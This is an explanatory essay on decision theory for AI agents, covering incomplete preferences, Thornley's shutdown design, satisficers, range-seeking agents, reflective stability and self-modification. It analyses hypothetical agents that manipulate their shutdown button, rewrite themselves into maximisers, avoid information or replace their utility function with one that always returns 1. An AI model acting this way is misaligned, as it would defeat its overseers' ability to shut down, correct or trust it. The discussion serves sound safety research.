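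Defenders of contracts have a better principle available. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that you should prefer one gamble to another if it gives you the same chances of outcomes you prefer. Suppose a coin decides which of two envelopes contains the conference and which contains the course, and £500 is added to the left-hand envelope. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent can't rank the contents of the two envelopes. But the left-hand one offers an even chance of the conference with £500 or the course with £500, and the right-hand one offers the same chances without the money, so by this principle the agent should prefer the left-hand one. A rival principle, Statewise Maximality, permits the agent to take the right-hand envelope because, however the coin lands, the agent won't prefer what is in the left-hand one. Francis and Gustafsson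 reject that principle in these cases.

If they are right, the Caprice Rule allows less arbitrary choice than it seems to. For example, we can compare two policies for the agent that may or may not be offered the £39,500 conference. Under the first, it tosses a fair coin at each step. Under the second, it keeps the conference only a quarter of the time at the first step and always accepts the cheaper conference when offered it.

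| Result | Coin toss at each step | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| £40,000 conference | 50% | 25% |
| £39,500 conference | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Course | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The alternative gives the same chance of the course and a better chance of the cheaper conference. By stochastic dominance, the agent should prefer it, so tossing a coin at each step is a dominated strategy even by Thornley's definition. To avoid that strategy, the agent must either always swap at the start or always accept the cheaper conference, though it can still choose at random at the other step. It is still willing to end up with a conference or a course, so the gap in its preferences remains, but it has lost some of the behaviour that revealed the gap.

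*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes a case in which the same manoeuvre is a safety problem. An agent has no preference about whether people press its shutdown button, but it prefers some futures without a press to others. It commits to causing a press in some of the worse futures without a press, and to preventing one in some other cases, so that it gets more of the futures it prefers. If it chooses the probabilities correctly, people press the button as often as before, but the agent has still manipulated the button to improve its results.

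Thornley replies, in the discussion of *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, that trammelling only turns gaps into preferences and can't reverse a preference the agent already has. On his proposal, the agent already prefers not resisting shutdown to resisting it, so trammelling wouldn't lead it to resist. This protects the design only where the agent already has that preference. The essay is still fairly optimistic, but says that adopting something like the Caprice Rule doesn't guarantee that an agent's behaviour will keep revealing gaps.

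Thornley's later design is closer to expected utility maximisation than its preference gaps suggest. The agents cannot rank lives of different lengths, but Thornley says that their preferences are complete in deployment. A deployed agent normally chooses between lotteries that each give some chance to every length, and it can compare those lotteries. It acts like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect its chance of shutdown at any moment.

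### Would the agent keep its gaps?

If the Caprice Rule protects an agent from loss, the agent has no reason to fill the gaps in its preferences, but it may have no reason to keep them either. An agent usually protects a preference because its reformed self would otherwise choose the wrong option. Thornley admits that this reason fails for gaps. If the booking agent came to prefer the course, it would choose the course, and its present self has no objection to that. He calls this a serious limitation of his proposal, because an agent indifferent to losing its gaps might lose the feature that keeps it safe.

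In the inequality n × f > r + s, the loss on the left and the harm s from the new preference are both zero for an agent that follows the Caprice Rule successfully. If the edit takes any effort, such an agent should leave the gaps in its preferences alone. But following the Caprice Rule also takes effort, because the agent has to remember what it turned down and look ahead to what it might be offered. A tie-breaking preference could save some of that effort. One of Thornley's critics argues that for any capable agent with gaps, there is a similarly capable agent with complete preferences that is often simpler. If so, even a small saving in memory could be enough to lead an indifferent agent to fill its gaps.

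Another reader suggested that the Caprice Rule completes the agent's preferences anyway, because the agent seems to add a preference each time it chooses between options it can't rank. On this view, the agent is indifferent to filling the gaps in its preferences now because it expects to fill them over time. Thornley doubts that this explains the indifference. He agrees that the rule moves the agent's preferences towards completeness, but says that they would become complete only after the agent had chosen from a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

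How fast this happens depends on whether past refusals still count in later decisions. Suppose the agent turned down a £35,000 conference two years ago and a £35,000 course last year, and must now choose between a conference and a course at £40,000 each. If the old refusals still counted, the rule would forbid both options. It makes more sense to treat each year's conference as a different outcome. The agent then starts each year with its gap intact, and the rule restricts it only within a single series of offers. An unlosing agent that recorded only the names of the events would still be bound by its old refusals.

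The decision theorist Tim L. Williamson argues that agents with gaps in their preferences will often prefer to keep them. If an agent fills a gap, its new preference will also affect its choices between other options, and some of those choices will look bad by its current preferences. Thornley said that the short version of the argument didn't convince him and that he hadn't yet read the long one. He was also considering another strategy, training agents to value their current pattern of preferences.

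The behaviour Thornley wants from his shutdown design is a possible example. Suppose the company will toss a coin to decide between the conference and the course. For £100, which it must pay however the coin lands, the agent can raise the chance of the course from 50 to 60 per cent. An agent that dislikes paying to shift the odds between things it can't rank will decline. If it edited itself to strongly prefer the course, it would pay. The present agent would consider that £100 wasted each time, so it has a reason to leave the two options unranked.

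But an agent with a gap won't necessarily dislike paying. Suppose the agent is like John and David's committee, and prefers one lottery to another only when every member does. A member who loves courses would gladly pay the £100 and a member who loves conferences would refuse, so the committee has a gap between paying and not paying. It would not see the edited agent's payment as a mistake, so Williamson's argument would give it no reason to turn down the edit in this case.

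## Agents that aim for enough, or for a set range, instead of the most

The agents described so far choose a better option over a worse one whenever they can rank the two and no earlier plan or choice stops them. A satisficer instead accepts any policy whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. Suppose the company asks the booking agent for a venue with an expected delegate rating of at least 7 out of 10. A satisficer would accept a venue expected to score 7.1 as readily as one expected to score 9.5. The designers supply the utility score here, and the agent's choices need not maximise it.

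The idea of satisficing, or aiming for enough, comes from the economist Herbert Simon. According to *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), satisficing is more than a way to approximate the best option with less effort, because reaching an acceptable result changes how the agent behaves. The paper studies an agent that tries unfamiliar actions until one meets its threshold, then sticks with that action. If the threshold is too high, the agent never settles on an action.

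### Why a satisficer might rewrite itself

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to edit itself has an easy way to reach its threshold, which is to become a maximiser. If U is the utility, then in general

E(U, if the agent becomes a maximiser of U) ≥ E(U, if it stays a satisficer).

A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes doesn't. So if a satisficer has any plan that reaches its threshold, it can also reach the threshold by becoming a maximiser, unless other agents penalise maximisers. Armstrong thinks editing itself into a maximiser is the easier way to succeed when the plan is complicated and the edit is simple. He concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

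The inequality shows that the edit is acceptable to a satisficer, but other options may be acceptable too. If the agent's expected utility will be above the threshold without the edit, it has no reason to prefer the edit, and its choice depends on how it breaks ties. Armstrong himself says in *Agents that don't become maximisers* that a satisficer may choose whatever a maximiser would choose, while a maximiser has to reject many policies that a satisficer would accept.

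Sometimes the edit is the only way to reach the threshold. A reader of the 2011 essay, who posts as BruceyB, imagines Sally the Satisficer on a game show, with a threshold of 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses them she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, since they meet her threshold, so as a satisficer she expects

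½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5.

As a maximiser she would refuse the 9, and would expect

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

She therefore rewrites herself before the coin toss. Her case is a counterexample to the claim in *Reflective stability*, a short reference entry, that a satisficer will always approve of building another satisficer.

But Sally could also keep her threshold and plan to refuse the 9 paperclips, as a resolute agent would. She would then act like a maximiser on this show. On another show, where several plans reached her threshold, she could still pick any of them.

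Satisficers may also cause trouble without editing themselves. Another reader pointed out that an easy way to get enough of something is often to build a machine that gathers as much of it as possible. The machine might keep gathering after the satisficer has enough.

### A limit on the average or on the outcome

Several readers thought that Armstrong had put the threshold in the wrong place. His satisficer applies it to the expected number of paperclips. It would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10, although it would almost certainly make none. The readers found it more natural to cap the count at 9 before taking the expectation. By that measure the gamble is worth almost nothing, and the agent would rather just make 9.

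However, an agent of the second kind is already an expected utility maximiser, with a utility function that stops rising at 9 paperclips. Armstrong suggests that it might obsessively recount its paperclips, because each count could make it slightly more certain that there are 9. He regards the disagreement as linguistic, since "satisficer" can mean this kind of agent or the first kind, which tends to become a maximiser.

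### An upper limit as well

A range-seeking agent wants its expected utility to lie between a lower and an upper limit. In *Agents that don’t become maximisers*, Armstrong describes it as maximising f(E(U)), where f is a function that neither rises throughout nor falls throughout. (This f is not the loss per lap in the earlier inequality.) In his example, f is 1 when the expected utility is strictly between 4 and 6, and 0 otherwise. This agent can't simply turn itself into a maximiser of U, because its expected utility might then exceed 6.

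Again, it matters whether the agent applies f before or after it takes the average.

| Lottery | E(U) | f(E(U)) | E(f(U)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for certain | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| An even chance of 0 or 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| A 90% chance of 5, otherwise 100 | 14.5 | 0 | 0.9 |

An agent that maximises E(f(U)) is an ordinary expected utility maximiser whose utility function is f(U). It wants the actual outcome to fall in the range, so it dislikes the coin toss in the second row. The range-seeking agent is content with the toss because the average, 5, falls in the range.

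The range-seeking agent can compare any two lotteries, and its preferences between them are transitive, but it violates independence. A certain 0 and a certain 10 are equally bad to it. Independence then requires a coin toss between 0 and 10 to be as bad as a coin toss between 10 and 10, which is a certain 10, but the agent prefers the toss between 0 and 10.

One reader worried that such an agent would still pursue intelligence and resources without limit, to stay in the range with a probability of 99.999 per cent rather than 99.9. Armstrong replied that the agent could do this but would not have to. If the range is 0.8 to 1, a policy with a 90 per cent chance of 1 and a 10 per cent chance of 0 has an expected utility of 0.9, which is already within the range, so the agent has nothing more to gain.

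### Three actions, one of them missing

Suppose the range-seeking agent has three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10. Somebody will remove one at random, and the agent will choose between the other two, so each of the three possible pairs is equally likely. As with the booking agent's three cities, eight policies specify a choice from every pair, and two of them are circular.

| From 0 and 5 | From 5 and 10 | From 0 and 10 | Average | Ranking, best first |
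|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 | 0, 5, 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 | 0, 10, 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.33 | 5, 0, 10 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | None (circular) |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | None (circular) |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 | 10, 0, 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.67 | 5, 10, 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.33 | 10, 5, 0 |

Only the two circular policies have an average between 4 and 6. Every other policy ranks the three actions, and differs from a circular policy by one reversed choice. Reversing that choice changes the circular policy's average by 5/3 or 10/3, and either change takes it out of the range.

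An expected utility maximiser that was indifferent between the three actions could also choose in a circle, but it would find the other six policies just as good, while the range-seeking agent rejects them. Armstrong makes the same point using a policy of choosing at random from whichever pair comes up. The range-seeking agent accepts this policy because it averages 5. A maximiser that accepts random choice from every pair must be indifferent within every pair, so it must accept all eight policies.

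### Once the agent learns which action is gone

The agent doesn't have to fix its choices in advance. It can wait until it learns which action is missing, then apply the same range to the remaining two. It takes 5 if 5 is available, and otherwise tosses a coin between 0 and 10. The overall average is 5, so the agent has no reason to change itself beforehand.

Armstrong says this stability is an artefact of the numbers. Suppose the actions are worth 0, 4 and 11 instead, with the same target range. The two circular policies still average 5. The other six average 1.33, 2.67, 3.67, 6.33, 7.33 and 8.67, which are all still outside the target range.

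But waiting is now unreliable. If the 11 is missing, the agent can't get an expected utility above 4, which is just outside the range. All its options then score zero, and it might as well toss a coin, for an average of 2. Suppose it achieves an average of 5 from each of the other pairs by choosing at random with suitable probabilities. Its overall average, before it knows which action is missing, is

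(2 + 5 + 5) ÷ 3 = 4.

This is also just outside the range. The agent can foresee the problem, so it has a reason to commit to its later choices before it knows which pair it will get.

If the range-seeking agent changes into a successor that makes a fixed choice from each pair, the successor has to choose in a circle, because the other six policies miss the range. The agent has more options if the successor may toss coins. For example, a successor that takes 4 whenever it can and tosses a coin between 0 and 11 averages 4.5. A utility function that ranks 4 first and the other two equal fits this successor. However, an agent maximising that function could also always choose 11 over 0, and it would then average 6.33, which misses the range. The successor therefore has to toss the coin as well as maximise the function, and the range-seeking agent has no reason to prefer it to a circular one.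 A maximiser of U itself would average 8.67, which also misses the range.

Armstrong calls the design "highly unstable" and expects it to change quickly into something else in most situations. But an unstable agent need not become a maximiser, and in this case the successors with fixed choices are less like maximisers than an agent with a settled ranking is.

### Preferring not to know

A range-seeking agent can do worse on average by looking at free information before it chooses, whereas an expected utility maximiser never does. In the example with 0, 4 and 11, suppose the agent can't edit its decision rule but can erase its knowledge of what each action is worth. If it erases the knowledge, it will have to choose at random from the remaining pair and will average 5. If it keeps the knowledge, it may average only 4. Armstrong gives this kind of erasure as an example of how an agent can benefit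 from ignorance.

He points out that if the agent can edit itself before the information arrives, the information can't hurt it, because it can become an agent that ignores what it learns. This assumes that the edit has no downside. If it does, the agent may do better by avoiding the information.

An agent has a different motive when it wants its future estimates to stay within limits. In discussion with readers, Armstrong imagines an agent that wants its degree of belief in some claim to be between 0.4 and 0.6, and a videotape that would show whether the claim is true. If its belief is already 0.5, it should avoid the tape. If its belief is 0.3, watching the tape won't help, because its belief would go to 0 or 1, but it could get somebody unreliable to watch the tape and describe it vaguely.

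The agent can't expect this to raise its belief on average. If it reasons correctly, the average of its possible later beliefs must equal its present belief, a principle known as conservation of expected evidence. It can still choose how the possibilities spread out. For example, a vague report might give it a 20 per cent chance of believing the claim to degree 0.5 and an 80 per cent chance of believing it to degree 0.25:

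0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.3.

The agent's chance of ending up in its range has now risen from zero to 20 per cent. A reader asked whether the agent could do better by persuading itself to trust a biased news source. Armstrong answered that the agent would have to evaluate that step with its present, unbiased judgement, so the principle would still apply.

The agent with the videotape differs slightly from the one with three actions. If an agent judges a plan only by the utility it expects now, information matters to it only when it changes what the agent will later do. The tape threatens only an agent that also cares what its later estimates will be. Satisficers can have the same problem. Armstrong tried to design one that would keep satisficing by requiring that its expected utility never fall below the threshold. He concluded that, after reaching the threshold, it would blind itself or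 turn itself off to avoid bad news.

### Choosing between two random numbers

*Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* calls the range-seeking agent a doubly bounded satisficer and tests it on a choice with many more possible pairs. The agent's expected utility must lie between two bounds, q and r. If the agent knows exactly what each policy will lead to, it can pick one whose utility lies between them. It could also become a maximiser of a new function that is 1 between the bounds and 0 elsewhere. The two designs behave differently only when the agent is uncertain about what its policies will lead to.

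In the essay's example, an agent sees two numbers, x and y, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and receives whichever it chooses. The right choice depends on a narrow target range for the agent's average.

- If the target is close to 1/2, it can choose at random. It could also maximise the new function, tossing a coin when neither number is in the range. But if it settles those ties by taking the higher number, its average rises to about 2/3 and it misses.
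- If the target is close to 2/3, it has to take the higher number nearly every time, like a maximiser of U. This is only because 2/3 happens to be the highest average it can get.
- For a target in between, it can take the higher number when both are above 1/2, and otherwise choose at random.

The essay gives the average for the last policy as 19/48, but this seems to be a slip. When both numbers are above 1/2, the higher one averages 5/6. The three cases (both above, one above and neither above) then give

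¼ × 5/6 + ½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ = 25/48.

The example works as intended when the target is moved to 25/48. The agent prefers 0.9 to 0.6 but is indifferent between 0.9 and 0.3, and between 0.6 and 0.3. No utility function over the numbers fits all three comparisons. But the agent doesn't have to follow this policy, because other policies have the same average.

The acceptable range could also have a gap. Suppose the agent accepts an average near 2 or near 8 but nothing in between, and it has one plan that averages 2 and another that averages 8. If a signal would lead it to follow each plan half the time, its average before receiving the signal would be 5, which is in the gap. The agent would rather not receive the signal, even though both plans are acceptable.

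### Extreme policies diluted with waste

The range-seeking agent is interesting for AI safety because a policy that maximises utility may have dangerous, unforeseen side effects. A satisficer can follow such a policy, but a range-seeking agent can't if the policy's expected utility is above its upper limit. Armstrong concedes that the agent could still mix the extreme policy with a deliberately inefficient one, and he says the design "isn't really any better" than a satisficer.

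The first three-action example shows how easy this is. An agent that always takes the highest number averages 8.33, and one that always takes the lowest averages 1.67. If the agent tosses a coin at the start to decide which to do, it averages 5. It would stay in the range with any probability of maximising from 35 to 65 per cent.

SatisfIA, a project that designs non-maximising AI agents, gives a more alarming case in *Aspiration-based designs 2*. Suppose people ask an agent to return the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. The agent could meet that target on average by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

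One of Armstrong's readers suggested limiting the variance of the utility as well as its average. In the three-action example, the coin toss between maximising and minimising has a variance of 16.7, and so do the two circular policies. Taking 5 whenever possible, and otherwise tossing a coin between 0 and 10, has a variance of 8.3, so a limit of 10 would allow only this policy. But an agent could also go to extremes to reduce the variance. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) suggest several safety criteria for choosing between acceptable actions, and advise against letting the agent fully optimise any of them. They would have it choose partly at random, with safer actions more likely.

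SatisfIA's basic method adjusts the target at each step. In its example, a household robot must bring home 2.5 apples on average, and apples come in packs of three. If it walks to the market, it will arrive in time and can buy one or two packs. If it takes public transport, it has a 2/3 chance of arriving before the market closes, so it can bring home any average from 2 to 4 apples. The target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way up that range.

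If the robot takes public transport and arrives in time, it can buy between 3 and 6 apples, so it sets a new target of 3.75, a quarter of the way up that range. It meets this target on average by buying two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise. If it arrives too late, its target becomes 0. The overall average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5, as required. The method provably meets any achievable target if the robot's model of the world is correct.

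The same method removes the need for self-modification in the example with 0, 4 and 11. The agent's target of 5 is halfway between the lowest and highest averages it can achieve, 1.33 and 8.67. When it learns which action is missing, it aims halfway between the remaining two by tossing a coin to choose between them. Its new target is 2, 5.5 or 7.5, depending on the missing action, and these average 5. Because the agent no longer applies its original range to every new situation, it won't later make a choice that it would now want to prevent.

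Dima and colleagues extend the method to targets with several measures, such as buying ten oranges or apples for at most €1 each. They also find that an agent can start as a satisficer and end up with upper limits on its later targets. It then avoids maximising in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would. Armstrong warned about the opposite change in 2011.

This depends on the agent carrying out the procedure itself. SatisfIA's *Aspiration-based designs 1* proposes hard-coding the decision rule, so that it can't emerge from training, but acknowledges that an agent that never maximises might still get another agent to maximise. Preventing that would require a further rule, which the project left outside its scope.

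## An agent that must choose its own successor

The satisficer and the range-seeking agent can have reasons to hand their later choices to a successor that decides differently. An expected utility maximiser has no such reason, because a successor with the same utility function does best by the maximiser's own standard. The essay *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* proves that, under two conditions, maximisers are the only agents without such a reason.

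The proof involves no broker or fees, which its author considers an advantage over money pumps, because an agent might not care about money, or might enjoy going round in circles and be willing to pay for it. Choosing a successor doesn't depend on the agent wanting more of anything. Suppose the company is retiring the booking agent and asks it to pick its replacement, which will then face a choice that nobody can yet foresee.

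### The two conditions

The theorem assumes a finite set of outcomes. A scenario is an ordered list of lotteries over those outcomes, one for each action the agent can take. Every scenario has the same number of actions, at least two. The agent may pick one action or randomise among several.

In the essay, an agent is consequentialist if its response depends only on the list of lotteries. An agent can meet this definition without choosing sensibly, for example by always taking the first option on the list or by picking at random. An agent whose choice also depends on what it turned down yesterday is not consequentialist.

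The other condition is reflective stability. In a succession problem, a leader picks a successor from several candidates. Chance then selects a scenario, with the same probabilities whichever candidate the leader picked, and the successor makes its choice. If we average what each candidate would get across the scenarios, we have one lottery per candidate, and the leader chooses among these lotteries as it would among any others.

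A candidate is a valid successor if, in every scenario, it would produce the same chances of each outcome as the leader would. A leader is reflectively stable if, whenever the candidates include a valid successor, the leader's choice leads to the same overall chances as appointing one. The reference entry *Reflective stability* uses the term for an agent that will only build successors that think as it does in some regard, as a paperclip maximiser only tries to build other paperclip maximisers. The theorem instead requires matching results, so a valid successor may work quite differently inside from the leader.

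### Aiming for 12

One of the essay's examples of a consequentialist is an agent that gives every outcome a number and picks the option whose expected value is closest to 12. Between options with expected values of 9 and 16, it picks the 9, which is 3 away from 12 rather than 4.

Now suppose this agent is choosing a successor, which will face one of two equally likely scenarios. Each scenario offers 9 or 16.

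| What the successor would do | Average | Distance from 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Take 9 in both scenarios, as the agent would | 9 | 3 |
| Take 9 in one and 16 in the other | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| Take 16 in both | 16 | 4 |

The agent prefers a successor that takes 9 once and 16 once, even though it would never take 16 itself. It is therefore not reflectively stable.

Letting the agent randomise doesn't solve the problem. Suppose it wants an average of 12. When offered 9 or 16, it can get exactly that by taking 16 with probability 3/7. If the other scenario offers only 9 or 10, it will take 10 there, so a copy of itself would average 11 across the two scenarios. The agent would prefer a successor that takes 10 in that scenario and randomises to average 14 in the first, because that successor would average 12 overall.

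### Two problems that look the same

The proof begins by constructing two succession problems that a consequentialist leader can't tell apart. Suppose an agent that always takes the first option on the list has to choose between two candidates.

- In problem A, one scenario lists Cardiff and then Amsterdam, and the other lists Amsterdam and then Cardiff. Each is equally likely. The first candidate always takes whatever comes first, like the leader. The second always takes Cardiff.
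- In problem B, one scenario again lists Cardiff and then Amsterdam. In the other, which is equally likely, every action leads to Cardiff. The first candidate takes Amsterdam when it can. The second takes whatever comes first, like the leader.

| Problem | First candidate | Second candidate | Valid successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam | Cardiff for certain | First |
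| B | Even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam | Cardiff for certain | Second |

The leader has the same list in front of it both times, so it must respond in the same way. Whatever it does, it fails to match a valid successor in at least one of the problems. (This leader appoints the first candidate both times and so gets problem B wrong.)

The general argument has the same structure. Let a and b be the lotteries that the leader ends up with in scenarios 1 and 2. Let d be a shift of probability from some outcomes to others, such as moving a 10 per cent chance from Cardiff to Amsterdam. Suppose the leader could have had a + d in scenario 1 and b − d in scenario 2. We can then construct two problems, each with two equally likely scenarios.

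| Scenarios | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | ½a + ½b (valid) | ½a + ½(b − d) |
| 1, and one where every action gives b − d | ½(a + d) + ½(b − d) | ½a + ½(b − d) (valid) |

In the second row, d and −d cancel, so the first candidate's lottery is ½a + ½b in both rows. The second candidate's lottery is also the same in both rows. The leader has to choose the first lottery in one problem and the second in the other, which is impossible unless d is zero.

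A direction is open in a scenario if the agent could have shifted the probabilities that way from the lottery it chose. A reflectively stable consequentialist can never have a direction open in one scenario and the opposite direction open in another. If one of the two shifts were larger, the agent could reduce it to the size of the other by tossing a weighted coin.

The two scenarios in this argument can be the same one, so a stable agent never tosses a coin between options with different results. If it did, it could have moved from the mixture towards either option. The agent that aims for 12 breaks the rule less obviously. It chooses 9 over 16, when it could have moved from 9 towards 16. But it also chooses an even chance of 9 or 16 over a certain 9, when it could have moved from 16 towards 9.

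### The separating plane

We can draw every lottery over three cities as a point in a triangle. Each corner is one city for certain, and a point nearer to a corner gives that city a higher probability. A scenario with three actions is a smaller triangle inside the large one, and the agent can reach any point in it by tossing coins to choose an action. We can show the open directions by drawing arrows from the point the agent chooses to every other point it could have reached.

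Shifts from different scenarios can be combined. Suppose one shift was open in scenario 1 and another in scenario 2. In a succession problem with both scenarios, some candidate could make both shifts. A stable leader gets the valid successor's lottery even though it could have had this candidate's, so the average of the two shifts is also open.

The argument rules out circular preferences in a stable agent. Suppose the booking agent takes Cardiff over Bangkok, Bangkok over Amsterdam, and Amsterdam over Cardiff. If it is equally likely to face either of the first two choices, a copy of the agent would get an even chance of Cardiff or Bangkok. A candidate that chose the other way each time would get an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. To be stable, the agent must choose the copy's lottery, which means turning down a shift in probability from Cardiff to Amsterdam. But when it chooses directly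 between those two cities, it takes Amsterdam and so turns down the opposite shift. It therefore can't be stable, even if nobody ever charges it for a trade.

We can slide all the arrows, from every scenario, so that they start at the same point. Any weighted average of two arrows is also one of the arrows, so their tips form a convex set, which contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The reversed arrows form a mirror image of this set. The two sets don't overlap, because the opposite of an open direction is never open.

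The hyperplane separation theorem guarantees that a flat boundary can separate two such sets in finitely many dimensions. The boundary is a line for three cities and a plane for four, where the lotteries fill a pyramid with triangular faces.

Every arrow then points to one side of the boundary or lies along it. This means that the agent always picks a lottery as far as possible to the other side. The direction at right angles to the boundary has one component for each outcome, and these components are the agent's utilities. For the earlier utilities of 1 for Cardiff, 0.75 for Bangkok and 0 for Amsterdam, the direction is 5 for Cardiff, 2 for Bangkok and −7 for Amsterdam, which is the same scale stretched and moved so that the numbers add up to zero. The position of the earlier lottery L in this direction is

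0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × (−7) = 1.1.

The rival lottery M comes to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−7) = 0.2, so the agent takes L, as before.

Only one direction can play this role. Any two different directions rank some pair of lotteries in opposite orders, so the agent can't obey both.

### Breaking ties like a dictionary

Some lotteries have equal scores in this direction. For example, Bangkok for certain scores 2, and so does a 75 per cent chance of Cardiff with a 25 per cent chance of Amsterdam. An ordinary maximiser may choose either one each time, but a reflectively stable maximiser can't sometimes take Bangkok and sometimes take the gamble, because that would leave opposite directions open.

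The separation argument therefore applies again among the lotteries that are level, and produces a second direction at right angles to the first. This direction gives Cardiff −3, Bangkok 4 and Amsterdam −1, or the same numbers with their signs reversed. With the first set, Bangkok scores 4 and the gamble −2.5, so the agent takes Bangkok whenever the two are level. The agent always needs one fewer direction than there are outcomes. It compares lotteries on each direction in turn, as a dictionary orders words letter by letter, and moves to the next only when all the earlier ones tie. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic ordering.

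The resulting maximiser is slightly unusual because it is never indifferent between two different lotteries, which violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. No mixture of Cardiff and Amsterdam is as good to it as Bangkok without being better. The mixture is better than Bangkok if the chance of Cardiff is above 75 per cent, and worse if the chance is 75 per cent or less. But the agent's choices always match those of a maximiser with the first set of utilities, so it still counts as an expected utility maximiser. A maximiser that tosses coins to break its ties isn't stable by the theorem's standard. We also can't defend arbitrary behaviour by giving every outcome the same utility, because the components have to add up to zero, so equal components would all be zero and wouldn't give a direction.

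The converse is easier to prove. In every scenario, a copy of a maximiser gets at least as much expected utility as any other candidate, so it also does at least as well on average over the scenarios. The later directions settle any ties in the same way.

### What an unstable agent turns into

The theorem identifies the agents that keep appointing successors like themselves. It doesn't establish what the other, unstable agents become, and they may turn into something other than a maximiser.

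The agent that aims for 12, for example, would most prefer a successor that takes 9 from one list and 16 from another, even though the two lists may be identical. That successor isn't consequentialist, so it is further from the theorem's maximiser than the agent was. If the only candidates are a copy of itself and an agent that always takes the highest number, the agent chooses the copy, because 9 is closer to 12 than 16 is. A series of such agents might eventually arrive at a maximiser, after which the behaviour would stop changing, but the behaviour could also change with every new successor.

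An unstable agent may also have no wish to change. The theorem counts the booking agent as unstable if it tosses a coin between the conference and the staff training course, but the agent may have no preference between a copy of itself and a successor that always picks the course. *Reflective stability* calls an agent reflectively consistent if it would approve of a successor like itself, even if it would also approve of a different one. Instability in the theorem's sense therefore gives an agent a motive to change only if it strictly prefers a different successor to a copy of itself, as the agent that aims for 12 does.

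### Which succession problems the agent expects

A stable leader has to choose correctly in every possible succession problem, and the proof relies on this. To rule out opposite open directions, the proof needs a scenario in which every action leads to the lottery b − d. A booking agent may never have to plan for such a scenario. If it appoints successors only for ordinary choices between venues, it could violate the theorem's conditions and still appoint a successor like itself every time.

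The scenarios also have to cover lotteries over every outcome, including unreachable ones such as the demolished halls. As with Savage's constant acts, some of the required options are impossible. For example, phoning the hall can't lead to "Cardiff, booked without phoning". We can avoid this by describing outcomes without reference to actions, but then the theorem wouldn't apply to an agent that cares how it makes its bookings.

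The essay concedes that people choose their own successors no more often than they meet money pumps, but it expresses the hope that something like the theorem will apply to thinking. When you settle on a plan and then receive new information, you combine the two to decide what to do, so choosing the plan is a little like choosing the agent you will be when the information arrives. If this worked, an agent would face succession problems all day, and the objection that they are rare would fail.

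But the author also gives reasons to doubt the comparison between thinking and choosing a successor. Thinking improves an agent's predictions, whereas choosing a successor doesn't change the probabilities in a succession problem. An agent can care about its thoughts for their own sake. It also has to work out what its lotteries are, while the theorem takes them as given. The author expects that the right version of the theorem for real minds has yet to be discovered. So for now the comparison is a research proposal and doesn't show that real agents face this pressure.

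### What the leader may take into account

The two problems in the proof look identical only because the leader ignores everything except the lotteries. A leader that can read the candidates' code and follows the rule "appoint a candidate that would act as I would" chooses correctly in both. Any agent, including the one that aims for 12, could adopt this rule and become reflectively stable without becoming a maximiser.

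The essay's first condition excludes the rule because the rule depends on how each candidate produces its lottery. Excluding it is reasonable for an agent that cares only about outcomes and judges every choice afresh. The agent that aims for 12 would have to accept an average of 9 when it could have had 12.5, which is a sacrifice by its present standard.

The condition also excludes agents that consult their own history, and this exclusion is harder to justify for several of them. The theorem doesn't apply to the unlosing agent, the resolute fund manager or an agent that follows the Caprice Rule, because they all take account of earlier choices or plans. An unlosing agent, for example, could pass its record to its successor, which would continue where it had stopped.

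Garrabrant's married couple are another case. If they had to appoint somebody to choose their home after Bob hears about the job, they would want that person to carry out their agreement, as they would themselves. They would reject a successor who reconsidered the choice between Atlanta and Boston, because that successor would send them to Boston. They therefore endorse a successor like themselves and still violate independence over places. This is possible because their choice of Atlanta depends on the chance Bob once had.

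So the condition plays much the same role as consequentialism in Hammond's argument for independence, and resolute agents reject both. The theorem adds least to the case against agents that could already avoid the money pumps. It is most informative about an agent that has no memory, judges each list afresh and expects to appoint successors for a very wide range of scenarios.

### Maximisers that could change their goals

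The converse half of the theorem is that a maximiser will appoint a successor like itself. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) examine this in a more realistic setting, where an agent acts repeatedly and can rewrite itself at any step. They wanted to test Omohundro's claim that an intelligent system will protect its goals, since it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions also pursue it.

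In this model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects either the policy or the utility function the agent uses at the next step. The agent adds up utility over time and gives less weight to later steps. Its utility depends only on what happens in the world, so it gets no direct reward or penalty for editing itself.

Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface and gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it judges the edit. Suppose each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total. Suppose also that the agent averages 0.5 a step by playing well, and would average 0.1 if it stopped trying.

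| How the agent judges the edit | Value if it edits | Value if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| By the utility function it will have afterwards | 10 | 5 |
| By its present function, assuming it will go on playing well | 5 | 5 |
| By its present function, foreseeing that it will stop trying | 1 | 5 |

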